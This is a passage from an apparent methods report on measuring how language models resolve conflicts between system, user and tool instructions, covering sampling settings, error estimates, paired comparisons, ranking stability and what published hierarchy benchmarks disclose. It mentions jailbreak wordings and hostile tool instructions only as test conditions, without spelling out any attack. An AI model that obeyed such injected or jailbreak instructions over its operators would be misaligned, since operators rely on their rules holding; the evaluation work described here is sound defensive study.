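Reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect on repeatability. It made runs agree less in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, but when Suzuki reduced reasoning to the minimum on eight deployments, labels became less stable on seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's API, the number of prompts with a changed label rose from 14 to 42 out of 70. The two studies used different tasks and models, so a tester can't assume that switching reasoning off will make a benchmark more repeatable.

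Many APIs no longer let the caller choose the temperature. Of Suzuki's 14 deployments, eight rejected temperature 0 and the four from Google accepted the value but ignored it. Kimi K2.5's documentation lists its temperature as fixed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* requested 0.5 for every model, but its gateway did not report the temperature Kimi used.

A setting that the API ignores is harder to notice than one it rejects. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* checked for ignored settings by comparing models' answers at temperatures 0 and 2. On several endpoints, the distribution of answers didn't change, so the study left those models out of its temperature sweep.

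Open-weight models can have hidden settings too. Developers often release a file of default sampling values with the weights, and serving software may use these defaults for any values the caller doesn't set. Hosted models also have defaults. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) set top-p to 1.0, which removes no tokens, for the hosted models in its temperature sweep, but Gemini Flash-Lite still used its default top-k.

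### A common temperature or each developer's own

The same temperature doesn't produce the same amount of randomness in every model, though using one for all of them seems fairer because no developer gains from a favourable setting. If all of a model's token scores doubled, it would need a temperature of 2 to keep the probabilities it had at 1. Model A's gap of 0.5 and model B's gap of 3 might partly reflect such a difference in scale.

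Greedy decoding avoids this problem, since multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the top token unchanged. It also makes open-weight tests easier to repeat. But it hides whether the top token leads by a little or a lot, and that difference will affect the outputs a developer sees when deploying the model with sampling. A benchmark that includes current hosted models also can't use temperature 0 throughout, because many APIs reject or ignore it.

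Temperature limits have also long differed between models. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) could set GPT and Gemini models as high as 2.0 but Claude only as high as 1.0. It chose "high" temperatures relative to each model's range, so the label covers quite different values.

Recommended values are better for a comparison that guides deployment, because they are the settings the developer expects people to use. The resulting score reflects both the model and its settings. The tester should choose between the general and the coding values before seeing any scores, so that no one can pick whichever set scores higher.

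A common setting is more useful for finding out why models differ, provided they all accept it. *Position, Role or Label?* ran gpt-oss at the sampling values for Qwen's thinking mode, so those values can't explain the differences between gpt-oss and the Qwen models with thinking on. But a customer who runs gpt-oss at other values might get a different score, and measuring the difference would take a second run at those values.

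## Estimating uncertainty and comparing models

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 conflict tests once each and score 80% and 83%. B may follow the hierarchy more often, or its higher score may be due to the choice of tests, their wording, the chat template or random sampling.

A standard error estimates how far a result would typically move if the tester repeated the experiment with new random choices. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result. Both depend on which choices the repetition would change, since rerunning the same prompts changes only the sampled responses, while a test written by someone else would also have different items and wordings.

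### Splitting the variance

The variance of a score is the square of its standard error, and variances from independent sources add up. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses this to split the error of an evaluation into parts. Adapted to a hierarchy test with N items, V wordings, F templates or role formats and R draws of each combination, a simplified version of the formula is

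Var(score) = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(format)/F + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(draw)/(NVFR).

Each σ² measures how much results vary from one unit of that kind to the next. The item × wording term is there because rephrasing can help on some items and hurt on others. The full formula has similar terms for other pairs.

R appears only in the last term. If a wording happens to raise a model's score by 5 points, it does so in every draw, so averaging more draws leaves the 5 points in place. The table shows this for invented but plausible values: a standard deviation of 5 points between wordings, one fixed template, no item × wording term, and a variance of 800 squared points each for items and draws. (Those two add up to 1,600, the variance of a single pass-or-fail reply at a pass rate of 80%.)

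| Design | Replies | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one wording, one draw | 500 | 5.3 |
| 500 items, one wording, three draws | 1,500 | 5.2 |
| 500 items, one wording, 100 draws | 50,000 | 5.2 |
| 100 items in each of five wordings, one draw | 500 | 2.9 |
| 500 items, each in all five wordings, one draw | 2,500 | 2.6 |

A hundred times as many replies barely changes the standard error, while spreading the original 500 over five wordings nearly halves it.

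Adding items doesn't remove the wording term either, so an interval that ignores it becomes less reliable as the test grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. Language models scored the matches, and the target was the average score over three judges and five prompts. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra matches narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

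The largest source of variance differs from test to test. On a safety benchmark, the three terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between items made up about 80% and the prompt terms 2.7%. Many hierarchy tests score responses with code instead of a judge, but their scores are more sensitive to wording than MMLU's, so neither result applies to them. A tester could estimate the terms for the actual test with a small pilot that runs a few dozen items in each of several wordings.

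The wordings must also require the same thing. One MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Messing excluded it because all the prompts had to require the same answer format. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%. Including the strictest rules in IH-Benchmark, which also prescribe a refusal, would inflate the variance attributed to wording in the same way.

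### Fixed and sampled settings

Which terms belong in the uncertainty formula depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a model follows system messages in general needs the term for wording, because the wording tested is a sample from many possible ones. A developer who only wants to know how the model treats one particular system message can omit that term, because the wording is fixed.

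Messing treats items and prompts as sampled, and temperature and model as fixed, because testers choose those two deliberately. Testers also choose a native chat template deliberately, so it fits the fixed group. A test that used only the native template can support a claim about that template, but its interval over items, however narrow, contains no information about other templates. With only one template (F = 1), we can't estimate σ²(format). Three templates give a very rough estimate, and since no one draws templates at random, it makes more sense to list the three scores.

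Some benchmarks treat even their items as fixed. In IH-Benchmark, the ± beside each score is the standard deviation over five runs of the same scenarios. McCauley and colleagues correctly describe it as run-to-run uncertainty, but a reader could easily mistake it for the full margin of error. On system-user conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.3 ± 0.3 and GPT 5.2 scored 90.8 ± 0.3. Based on the reruns alone, the 0.5-point gap is more than two standard errors. But if the 499 scenarios are treated as a sample, a score near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, even before allowing for the benchmark's weighting, so a new set of scenarios could easily reverse the order.

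Messing advises treating intervals that reflect only variation between reruns as lower bounds on uncertainty. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, using data from 17 models and six harnesses, the programs that supply an agent's system prompt and tools. The published intervals, which reflected only rerun variation, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also included variation across tasks and harnesses, all 16 pairs overlapped. How much a harness helped or hurt a particular model varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

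### Comparing 80% with 83%

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for two models. If A and B had taken different sets of 500 items, the calculation would be:

- standard error of A: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 1.79 points
- standard error of B: √(0.83 × 0.17 / 500) = 1.68 points
- standard error of the difference: √(1.79² + 1.68²) = 2.45 points

The 95% interval for B's lead is 3 ± 4.8, or −1.8 to 7.8 points.

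Since both models took the same items, the tester can compare them item by item. Let d be +1 when only B follows the higher-ranked instruction, −1 when only A does, and 0 when their outcomes match. If the outcomes differ on 15% of the 500 items, a 15-item gap means that only B followed the instruction on 45 of those 75 items and only A did on 30. The variance of d is 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149, so the paired standard error is √(0.149 / 500) = 1.73 points, and the interval narrows to −0.4 to 6.4 points.

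Pairing helps because an item that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so its effect cancels out in the difference. If the outcomes were unrelated, A and B would disagree on about 30% of items and pairing would not help. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. The example fits this rule (1.73 against 1.79), but the rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, so conflict tests may not follow it.

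If the claim covers more than one phrasing, the error estimate has to include variation between wordings. Only wording effects that differ between A and B matter, because a wording that raises both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose B's lead varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the tester spreads the 500 items over five wordings. Wording then contributes a standard error of 4 / √5 = 1.79 points, and the total standard error is √(1.73² + 1.79²) = 2.49 points.

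| What the interval covers | Standard error | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Items, unpaired | 2.45 | −1.8 to 7.8 |
| Items, paired | 1.73 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| Items, paired, and five wordings | 2.49 | −1.9 to 7.9 |
| Items, paired, and one wording | 4.36 | −5.5 to 11.5 |

The gain from pairing is gone. Five wordings also give only a rough estimate of the 4 points, and allowing for that widens the third interval to about −2.3 to 8.3.

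To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points with a single fixed wording, the tester needs about 1,300 paired items, or 2,600 per model without pairing. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does this kind of calculation. To support a claim about wordings in general, the tester would need at least 14 wordings, even with unlimited items. With only five, variation between wordings alone would leave a standard error of 1.79 points.

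An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equal, or that changing the template has no effect. The paired interval above is compatible with a lead of 6 points. To support a claim of no difference, the tester has to decide beforehand the largest difference that counts as negligible, say 2 points, and the whole interval must lie within that distance of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it detects must be a false alarm.

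### Prompts that share a scenario

The calculations so far assume that the items are independent. Hierarchy benchmarks often write many prompts from one scenario, by rewording it, translating it or swapping the order of the instructions. A model that fails one version will probably fail the others, so five versions contain less information than five separate scenarios. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of prompts i and j that share a scenario:

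SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where n is the number of prompts, s is a prompt's score and s̄ is the average. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If every scenario has m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 500 items are really 100 scenarios in five versions each, and the difference between A and B has a correlation of 0.5 within a scenario. The variance triples, and the paired standard error rises from 1.73 to 3.0 points.

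Miller found corrections of this size in real tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

The benchmark of Balp-Straffon and colleagues could need a larger correction because its 4,100 prompts cover only 41 conflicts. If a model's rate of following the system instruction varied between conflicts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for conflicts in general would be 20 / √41 = 3.1 points. Treating the 4,100 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.8 points at a rate near 50%.

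The bootstrap handles clusters without a special formula. A program picks scenarios at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every prompt and sampled reply from each chosen scenario, recalculates the score, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores gives the 95% interval. Resampling individual replies instead would treat the versions of a scenario as independent and make the interval too narrow.

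Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, but it is useful for other hierarchy scores. Examples are IH-Benchmark's average of category averages and a share of decided replies, where the denominator also changes from sample to sample.

Another option is a mixed model, which estimates a separate offset for each scenario. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the simple form of this model assumes correlation is equally strong in every cluster, whereas Miller's formula does not.

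### Many comparisons at once

Testing 32 configurations against each other takes 496 comparisons. If all were equally good, about 25 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. With more than two models, a tester can start with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether any differ and is equivalent to the paired test when there are only two. To find out which ones differ, the tester must then correct for the number of pairs. *evalci* corrects for all pairs, so users can't weaken the correction by counting only the comparisons they want to report.

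*Position, Role or Label?* sends each trial three times, except in its experiment on written priority ranks, where it sends each trial once. It computes its intervals from 2,000 resamples of scenarios, keeping all of a scenario's trials and draws together. When it compares two layouts, such as a real system message and labelled user text, it resamples both layouts of a scenario together, so the comparison is paired.

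The study lists 2,103 tests, each usually applying one measure to one model-mode on one half of the scenarios. If there were no real effects, about 105 would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so the researchers applied two corrections to the whole list.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k / 2,103, where k is its place in the list. Every result up to that point counts as significant, and the expected share of false positives among them is at most 5%. This gave 1,299 significant results, with a p-value cutoff of about 0.031. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 2,103, or about 0.00002, the next with 0.05 / 2,102, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This gave 892 significant results.

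Benjamini-Hochberg suits a survey of many models in which a few false positives do little harm. Holm is safer when a decision depends on one particular result, such as a finding that the model a developer plans to use follows a rule better when the rule is in the system message.

Neither correction helps if researchers form the hypothesis after seeing the data. The team explored the Qwen 3 results freely, then wrote down the findings before computing any measure on Qwen 3.5 or gpt-oss. They looked for further patterns in a random half of the scenarios and tested them unchanged on the other half. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the effect of message boundaries held on both halves in all 26 model-modes, and the loss from the real system role in tool and file-write tasks held in 25.

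Weaker patterns held up less well. On the full data, thinking made models follow the operator's line less often at five of the seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, but only two of these results held on both halves of the scenarios. Some of the other three may still be real, because an effect that is detectable in the full set can be undetectable in half of it.

These safeguards don't cover settings the study never varied. The study used one label wording for each source and one chat template for each model family. The bootstrap intervals account for variation across scenarios of the same kind, but not for a change of label, such as "Company rules" in place of "Operator policy for this deployment".

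### How many draws are enough

Extra draws per item soon add little precision to an average score. Miller gives an example where the pass rates of individual items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one draw per item, two draws cut the variance of the average by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited draws would cut it by two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of items. If adding an item takes no more work than adding a draw, new items are the better choice, because they reduce the variance from both the draws and the choice of items.

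Averaging over more draws helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing cancels much of the noise from the items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of a typical difference at 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 to 2 points paired with many draws averaged. The benefit depends on the temperature. On another programming test, the draws caused most of the paired noise at temperature 0.8, but the items caused most of it at 0.2.

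Miller warns against lowering the temperature to remove this noise. In the evenly spread example, greedy decoding turns every pass rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. That removes the noise from the draws but triples the item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated draws can't reduce that variance. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

A tester who wants to know how a model usually responds to each prompt needs a different number. Larsen took Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful requests and measured how often the majority label from a few draws matched the majority label from all five draws at the same temperature.

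| Temperature | Agreement with one draw | Agreement with three draws | Draws needed for more than 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 5 |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 5 |

Larsen recommends ten draws for results pooled over several temperatures. The values of five in the table are minimums, because the experiment had only five draws per temperature, and a result from all five necessarily matches itself. Conflict items may need more draws than refusals if their two options are more closely matched.

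These figures don't mean that a one-draw score at temperature 1 is wrong by 10 points. Errors on individual prompts go both ways and partly cancel in an average, so one draw on each of many items still gives an unbiased average for that temperature. The number of draws should follow from the purpose:

| Purpose | Draws per item |
|---|---|
| Average score of one model | One to three, with any remaining budget spent on items and wordings |
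| Small difference between two models on the same items | More, until the draw part of the error is well below the item part |
| Usual outcome of each prompt | One, three or at least five, depending on temperature |
| Pass rate of one important item, to within 10 points | About 90 for a rate near 60% |

### Whether a ranking holds

The ranking of models on a benchmark can change even when no score moves much. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of standard benchmarks without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos, extra line breaks or paraphrases. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the order most, with rank correlations (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Splitting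 words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

These changes accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models, compared with Messing's 2.7% for prompts on MMLU, but the two figures measure different things. Romanou and colleagues measured whether individual answers flipped between right and wrong, while Messing measured the error of an average over hundreds of items, where flips in opposite directions cancel out. The studies also used different models and kinds of change, and Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure may include some noise from the draws.

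On other benchmarks, the stability of model rankings depends on the task. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) changed the sentence structure of prompts and compared model rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that swap places. On MMLU, a knowledge test, τ was 0.99, so about one pair in 200 swapped. On SQuAD, a reading test, τ was 0.87, or about one pair in 15, and gpt-oss-120b rose from 14th place to 9th. A stable ranking on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that the ranking on an instruction hierarchy test will be stable.

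The bootstrap can produce an interval for a rank as well as for a score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) did this for embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search. It recalculated a leaderboard 1,000 times and reported the middle 90% of each model's ranks. It also gave each model its best prompt and its rivals their worst, and all six models reached or came close to first place. A hierarchy benchmark could run the same check with system wordings. If a model given its best wording still can't overtake a rival given its worst, wording probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

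Averaging over wordings usually makes a ranking steadier. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind evaluations, tested seven small models on 20 altered versions of each question, which made the error bars noticeably smaller and sometimes changed the models' order. Benchmarks that use a language-model judge can also average over versions of the judge's prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took the most common verdict from five paraphrases, and it agreed with people better than the verdict from a single prompt did. A classifier that picked out the stable cases cut the average number of calls from 5 to 1.99.

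### Averages, ranges and worst cases

An average over wordings is the right summary when wording varies by accident, as when developers write the same rule in their own words. It is misleading when someone chooses the wording to get a result. An attacker can try many phrasings and keep the one that works, so a security test should report the score for the worst user wording. The two Llama models tested by Balp-Straffon and colleagues followed the system message in 2% of conflicts or fewer under the jailbreak wording. An average over all five user wordings would partly hide this.

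Developers can also test several system messages and deploy the best. That message's score is a fair guide to what they can achieve, provided they measure it again on new items, because the winner of a small trial often owes its score partly to luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt often changed when the test was small. It suggests choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest average, which favours prompts that do well consistently.

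Reporting the range of scores is better than reporting the average when the few settings tested, such as a native template and two substitutes, don't represent a larger population. For example, scores of 80%, 78% and 40% average 66%, which isn't close to any of them.

The worst score and the range of scores also depend on how many wordings the tester tried. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 80%, and follow a bell curve, the expected worst score is about 74% among five wordings and 71% among twenty. So worst scores are comparable between models only if all the models were tested on the same wordings and the same number of items. Under the same assumptions, a tester who publishes only the best of five wordings will report a score that is about 6 points too high on average.

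Evaluators can also take the worst case for each item separately. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests reporting three numbers: the share of questions a model gets right in every paraphrase, its average accuracy across paraphrases, and the share it gets right in at least one. In a hierarchy test, the first number is the share of conflicts in which the model follows the higher-ranked instruction in every paraphrase.

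The strict share, like a flip rate, needs a baseline from repeated identical prompts, because random variation lowers it even when wording has no effect. A model that follows the system message with probability 0.9 on every item, in any wording, passes all five versions only 59% of the time.

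## Which settings to fix, vary and report

The right settings for comparing models depend on the purpose of the comparison. A company about to deploy a model wants to know how it behaves with the developer's own chat template, sampling values and recommended place for the operator's rules. A researcher studying why two models differ has to send both the same instructions through one controlled interface. A team with time to tune its prompts wants to know how well each model performs at its best setting, which may differ between models.

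| Question | Same for every model | Each model's own | Varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the models behave as shipped? | Items, wordings, checker, draws per item | Template, role for the operator's rule, default system prompt, sampling values, reasoning setting | Wording |
| How do they behave under one interface? | Role, position and label of each instruction; sampling values, dates, tool lists, reasoning on or off | The markers in the template | One setting at a time |
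| How well can each do at its best? | The list of settings to try, the items for choosing among them, and fresh items for the final score | The winning setting | Everything a developer can change |

Even the controlled interface uses each model's own markers, because a different template would remove part of the role signal that the test measures.

### One pair of models under all three questions

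*Position, Role or Label?* comes close to answering all three questions for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, two models of similar size. The table shows the percentage of decided replies that followed the operator's line in the paper's Operator experiment, with thinking on.

| Question | Where the operator's line goes | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | System or developer message, first | 74.9 | 42.3 | gpt-oss by 32.6 |
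| One interface | Labelled user text, first | 67.9 | 47.1 | gpt-oss by 20.8 |
| One interface | Labelled user text, last | 54.2 | 60.1 | Qwen by 5.9 |
| Best setting | Developer message, last, for gpt-oss; labelled user text, last, for Qwen | 87.6 | 60.1 | gpt-oss by 27.5 |

A developer who plans to put a rule at the top of the conversation should look at the first row. The two models differ by 33 points there, but 12 of those points disappear when both receive the operator's policy as user text, so the 33 points don't measure the difference in how firmly the models hold to the policy. Moving that text to the end puts Qwen ahead. Both middle rows are properly controlled, so a researcher should report results for every layout that both models accept.

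The first row only approximates the models as shipped, because gpt-oss ran at Qwen's sampling values and at high reasoning effort. The last row uses each model's best layout, out of four for gpt-oss and three for Qwen, chosen using the same replies that supply the score. The resulting bias is probably small compared with gaps this large. A search over dozens of wordings would need fresh items for the final score, which WhoWins could supply because its scenarios have a fixed split into two halves.

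### What published evaluations disclose

Readers can tell what a published score measures only if the paper describes its settings. The table compares four evaluations that test conflicts between roles.

| Setting | IHEval | Control Illusion | IH-Benchmark | WhoWins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Not stated | Not stated | Names the serving route: hosted APIs, or vLLM for self-hosted models | Each model's own, from a fixed revision |
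| Role mapping | Not stated | Not stated | Names the gateway, LiteLLM, and the APIs behind it | System message on Qwen, developer message on gpt-oss |
| Models without a system role | Mentions the problem; treatment not stated | Not stated | Every item has a system message | None tested |
| Sampling values | Temperature 0 | Not stated | Provider defaults, 8,192-token limit | All values listed |
| Runs | Not stated | Not stated | Five | Three draws; one in the priority-rank test |
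| Model version | Dates or version numbers for some models | Dates for GPT and Claude models, names for the rest | Gateway identifiers | Fixed revision of the weights |
| Model replies | Release not stated | Release not stated; code and data public | Promised after peer review | Promised separately; code and scenarios public |

The gaps matter most for models that treat system messages unusually. Zhang and colleagues cite Mistral when they mention models that did not distinguish system messages from user messages, and two of their 13 models come from Mistral. The paper doesn't show what text those two received. Mistral-Large scored 25.2 on single-turn formatting conflicts but 60.0 on multi-turn ones, the highest multi-turn score in the study. A template that placed the system text next to the latest user message could cause this jump, and so could Mistral's training. One rendered prompt would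 show whether the template is a possible cause.

A similar doubt applies to another IHEval task, in which the model has to find the shortest username in a tool's output. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 91.0 when everything was in one message, 0.0 when the same compatible instructions were in separate roles, and 0.0 when the instructions conflicted. The score of 0.0 without a conflict suggests that the model couldn't use the tool message at all, perhaps because of the message's format.

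*Control Illusion* (Geng et al.) shows control prompts with the system message marked "Empty". For Qwen2.5-7B, this could mean a blank system turn or, if the script sent no system message, a turn containing Qwen's default system message. The paper also lists Llama-3.1-8B without "Instruct", the word that distinguishes Meta's chat model from its base model. The main tests probably used the Instruct version, since the paper names it when describing fine-tuning.

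McCauley and colleagues list the identifier they sent to the gateway for each configuration, with a placeholder wherever they used a custom Amazon profile. They also report that, out of 430,080 evaluations, they excluded 31 for API errors and 10 because the judge failed. They counted 1,145 empty replies and 326 bad tool calls as failures. These counts show that exclusions had almost no effect on the averages.

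Reports need to state which version of IH-Benchmark they used, because two scores on it may come from different sets of scenarios. *Position, Role or Label?* describes the benchmark as 2,336 scenarios from 44 families of constraints, tested on 37 model variants. The revised paper describes 2,688 scenarios, 48 families and 32 configurations.

ManyIH and IH-Challenge don't fit the table. ManyIH puts its conflicting instructions in one message, so the role mapping matters much less than the wording of the priority rule. Zhang and colleagues print that rule in full, including that the later of two conflicting instructions wins if both have the same number. They also link to their code and dataset.

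IH-Challenge is mainly training data, but unlike the four evaluations in the table, OpenAI's results for it distinguish system messages from developer messages. *Position, Role or Label?* reports that training raised GPT-5-Mini's average over 16 robustness benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the tests behind the 94.1% figure because the trained model is internal.

### The serving record of WhoWins

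WhoWins has the most complete record of the four. It fixes each model at one revision of its published weights and uses that revision's chat template, so later template edits can't alter a rerun. It also sets every sampling value explicitly in each request.

| Setting | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM version | 0.8.5.post1 | 0.28.0 | 0.28.0, with a 0.28.1 pre-release for two gpt-oss-120b experiments |
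| Number format | float16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16, with expert weights in the four-bit MXFP4 format |
| Temperature and top-p, thinking off | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.8 | Always reasons |
| Temperature and top-p, thinking on | 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.6 and 0.95 |
| Top-k | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Min-p and penalties | Off | Off | Off |
| Output limit | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |

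In a dry run, the program checks for dropped, renamed or rejected messages without sending anything, so a tester can find a forbidden layout before using GPU time. For gpt-oss, the researchers rendered prompts with a named version of OpenAI's harmony library and used the same conversation date in every request.

The record also shows weaknesses in the study's own comparisons. *Position, Role or Label?* warns that a contrast between model families doesn't isolate one cause, because software and number format also differed. The researchers also used their own parser to separate Qwen 3's reasoning from its answers, but used vLLM's for most models. If one parser left some reasoning in the answer, the checker would score text that the other parser would have removed.

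The paper's main comparison across families is safer. With the operator's line first in the Ladder experiment, gpt-oss-120b followed it in 75.7% of decided replies and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 36.8%. The paper says both ran on vLLM 0.28, but its serving table shows that gpt-oss-120b used the 0.28.1 pre-release for this experiment. Such a small version difference is unlikely to cause a gap of 39 points, though it would be a serious objection if the gap were 2 points.

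A reader can even check the number of replies. The seven experiments call for 74,820 replies from each Qwen 3 or gpt-oss model-mode and 70,680 from each Qwen 3.5 model-mode, which has fewer layouts. The expected total is

12 × 74,820 + 14 × 70,680 = 1,887,360,

four more than the 1,887,356 replies that the study scored. The scripts that produced the paper's tables are not in the public repository, however, so until the replies come out, a reader can rerun the study but not recompute its figures.

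### A minimum report

A useful report can be much shorter than the WhoWins appendices. The middle column below shows such a report for an imaginary test of an open-weight model. The last column gives the closest equivalent for a hosted model.

| Item | Imaginary run | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Behaviour as shipped | Same |
| Benchmark | Version 1.2, 500 conflicts, each in a separate scenario | Same |
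| Model | Model A 14B, weight revision 3f9c1e7 | Full identifier and dates of the test |
| Server | vLLM 0.28.0, bfloat16, one H100, 16 requests at once | Provider, hosting company and gateway version |
| Template | File from the same revision, unmodified; no tools | Not observable |
| Role mapping | System stays system; no requests blocked | Role sent, and results of the checks for silent conversion |
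| Rendered prompt | One full example per condition, with token numbers | Full request and reported number of input tokens |
| Wording | Five paraphrases with 100 items each, all texts attached | Same |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20, min-p 0, no penalties, thinking off, limit of 4,096 tokens | Values sent, and which ones the API rejects or ignores |
| Draws | Three per item, with seeds | Three per item, with seeds if the API accepts them |
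| Checker | Code version 1.2; refusals and questions count as following neither | Same |
| Exclusions | None | API errors, by condition |
| Outputs | All 6,000 replies published | Same, where the provider's terms allow |

The results need counts as well as percentages. The numbers here are invented too, and each condition has 1,500 replies.

| Condition | Follows system's instruction | Follows user's instruction | Follows neither | Main rate |
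|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 1,080 | 300 | 120 | 72.0% |
| Same-channel control | 780 | 630 | 90 | 52.0% |
| System's instruction alone | 1,440 | Not applicable | 60 | 96.0% |
| User's instruction alone | Not applicable | 1,455 | 45 | 97.0% |

The report would give the hierarchy score as 72.0%, with a 95% interval of 67.8 to 76.2% that accounts for variation across items, draws and wordings. A reader who prefers to count only decided replies can calculate that score from the reported counts as 1,080 / 1,380 = 78.3%.

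The controls help explain the 72%. The model follows the system instruction 96% of the time when no other instruction conflicts with it, so the conflict accounts for most of its failures. The same-channel control gives a System Authority Delta of +20 points, which includes any effect of splitting the instructions across two messages.

IH-Benchmark has a different kind of no-conflict control. In its system-user tests, McCauley and colleagues keep the system's rule and pair it with a compatible user request. Unlike testing an instruction alone, this also tests whether the model can handle both messages together. Models averaged 96.6% on these controls and 98.3% on those with harmless tool output.

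A reply can pass and still be useless, for example when the model resists a hostile instruction by abandoning the user's task. McCauley and colleagues had a judge assess 10,000 passing replies from user-tool conflicts. It rated 79.0% as fully completing the user's task and 16.8% as substantially completing it. The remaining 4% or so passed without substantially completing the task. A developer would want this figure next to the hierarchy score.

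### What guidance and evaluation tools cover

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The draft covers benchmarks in general, from choosing one to reporting results. People who run instruction hierarchy tests also need a more specific list of settings, because these tests have some that most benchmarks lack, such as the role that carries each instruction.

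Evaluation tools affect practice more directly, because many testers keep the defaults. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, one of the most widely used, applies a chat template in its 0.4 releases only if the tester adds `--apply_chat_template`. Without it, a system instruction supplied through `--system_instruction` becomes plain text at the front of the prompt. This default suits base models and multiple-choice questions, but it would turn a test of system-user conflict into the control condition, where both instructions arrive in the same channel. The harness saves the template and the system instruction with the results, so a reader with the results file can detect the mistake.

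Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, natively uses role-tagged messages and can log the raw request sent to a provider. That log contains much of what a report on a hosted model needs, but it can't record what the provider does to the request afterwards.

### What a full report costs

Most of the minimum report takes almost no extra work, since the tester already has the version numbers, prompts and sampling values. The controls and repeated draws add most of the work. Sending 500 conflicts once takes 500 replies, while the imaginary run needs 6,000. A tester who can't collect that many should drop the extra draws before the controls. One draw in all four conditions takes 2,000 replies and still shows whether the model can follow each instruction and what difference the system role makes.

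Another drawback of publishing everything is that test items on the public web can end up in training data. A later model might then score well on those conflicts without handling new ones any better. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios private, publishing the settings and replies for the rest, and comparing scores on the two sets over time.

A tester can't be sure of reporting the full input to a hosted model, because the provider can add text and change messages without the tester seeing it. A report should mark details the tester can't see as "not observable", so that readers can distinguish them from details the tester forgot to record. If the study compares models as shipped, any hidden text is part of the product, and its effects belong in the result. But a tester comparing models under one interface can't confirm that a hosted model received the same input as the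 others, so any claim about the cause of a difference should rest on open-weight models.
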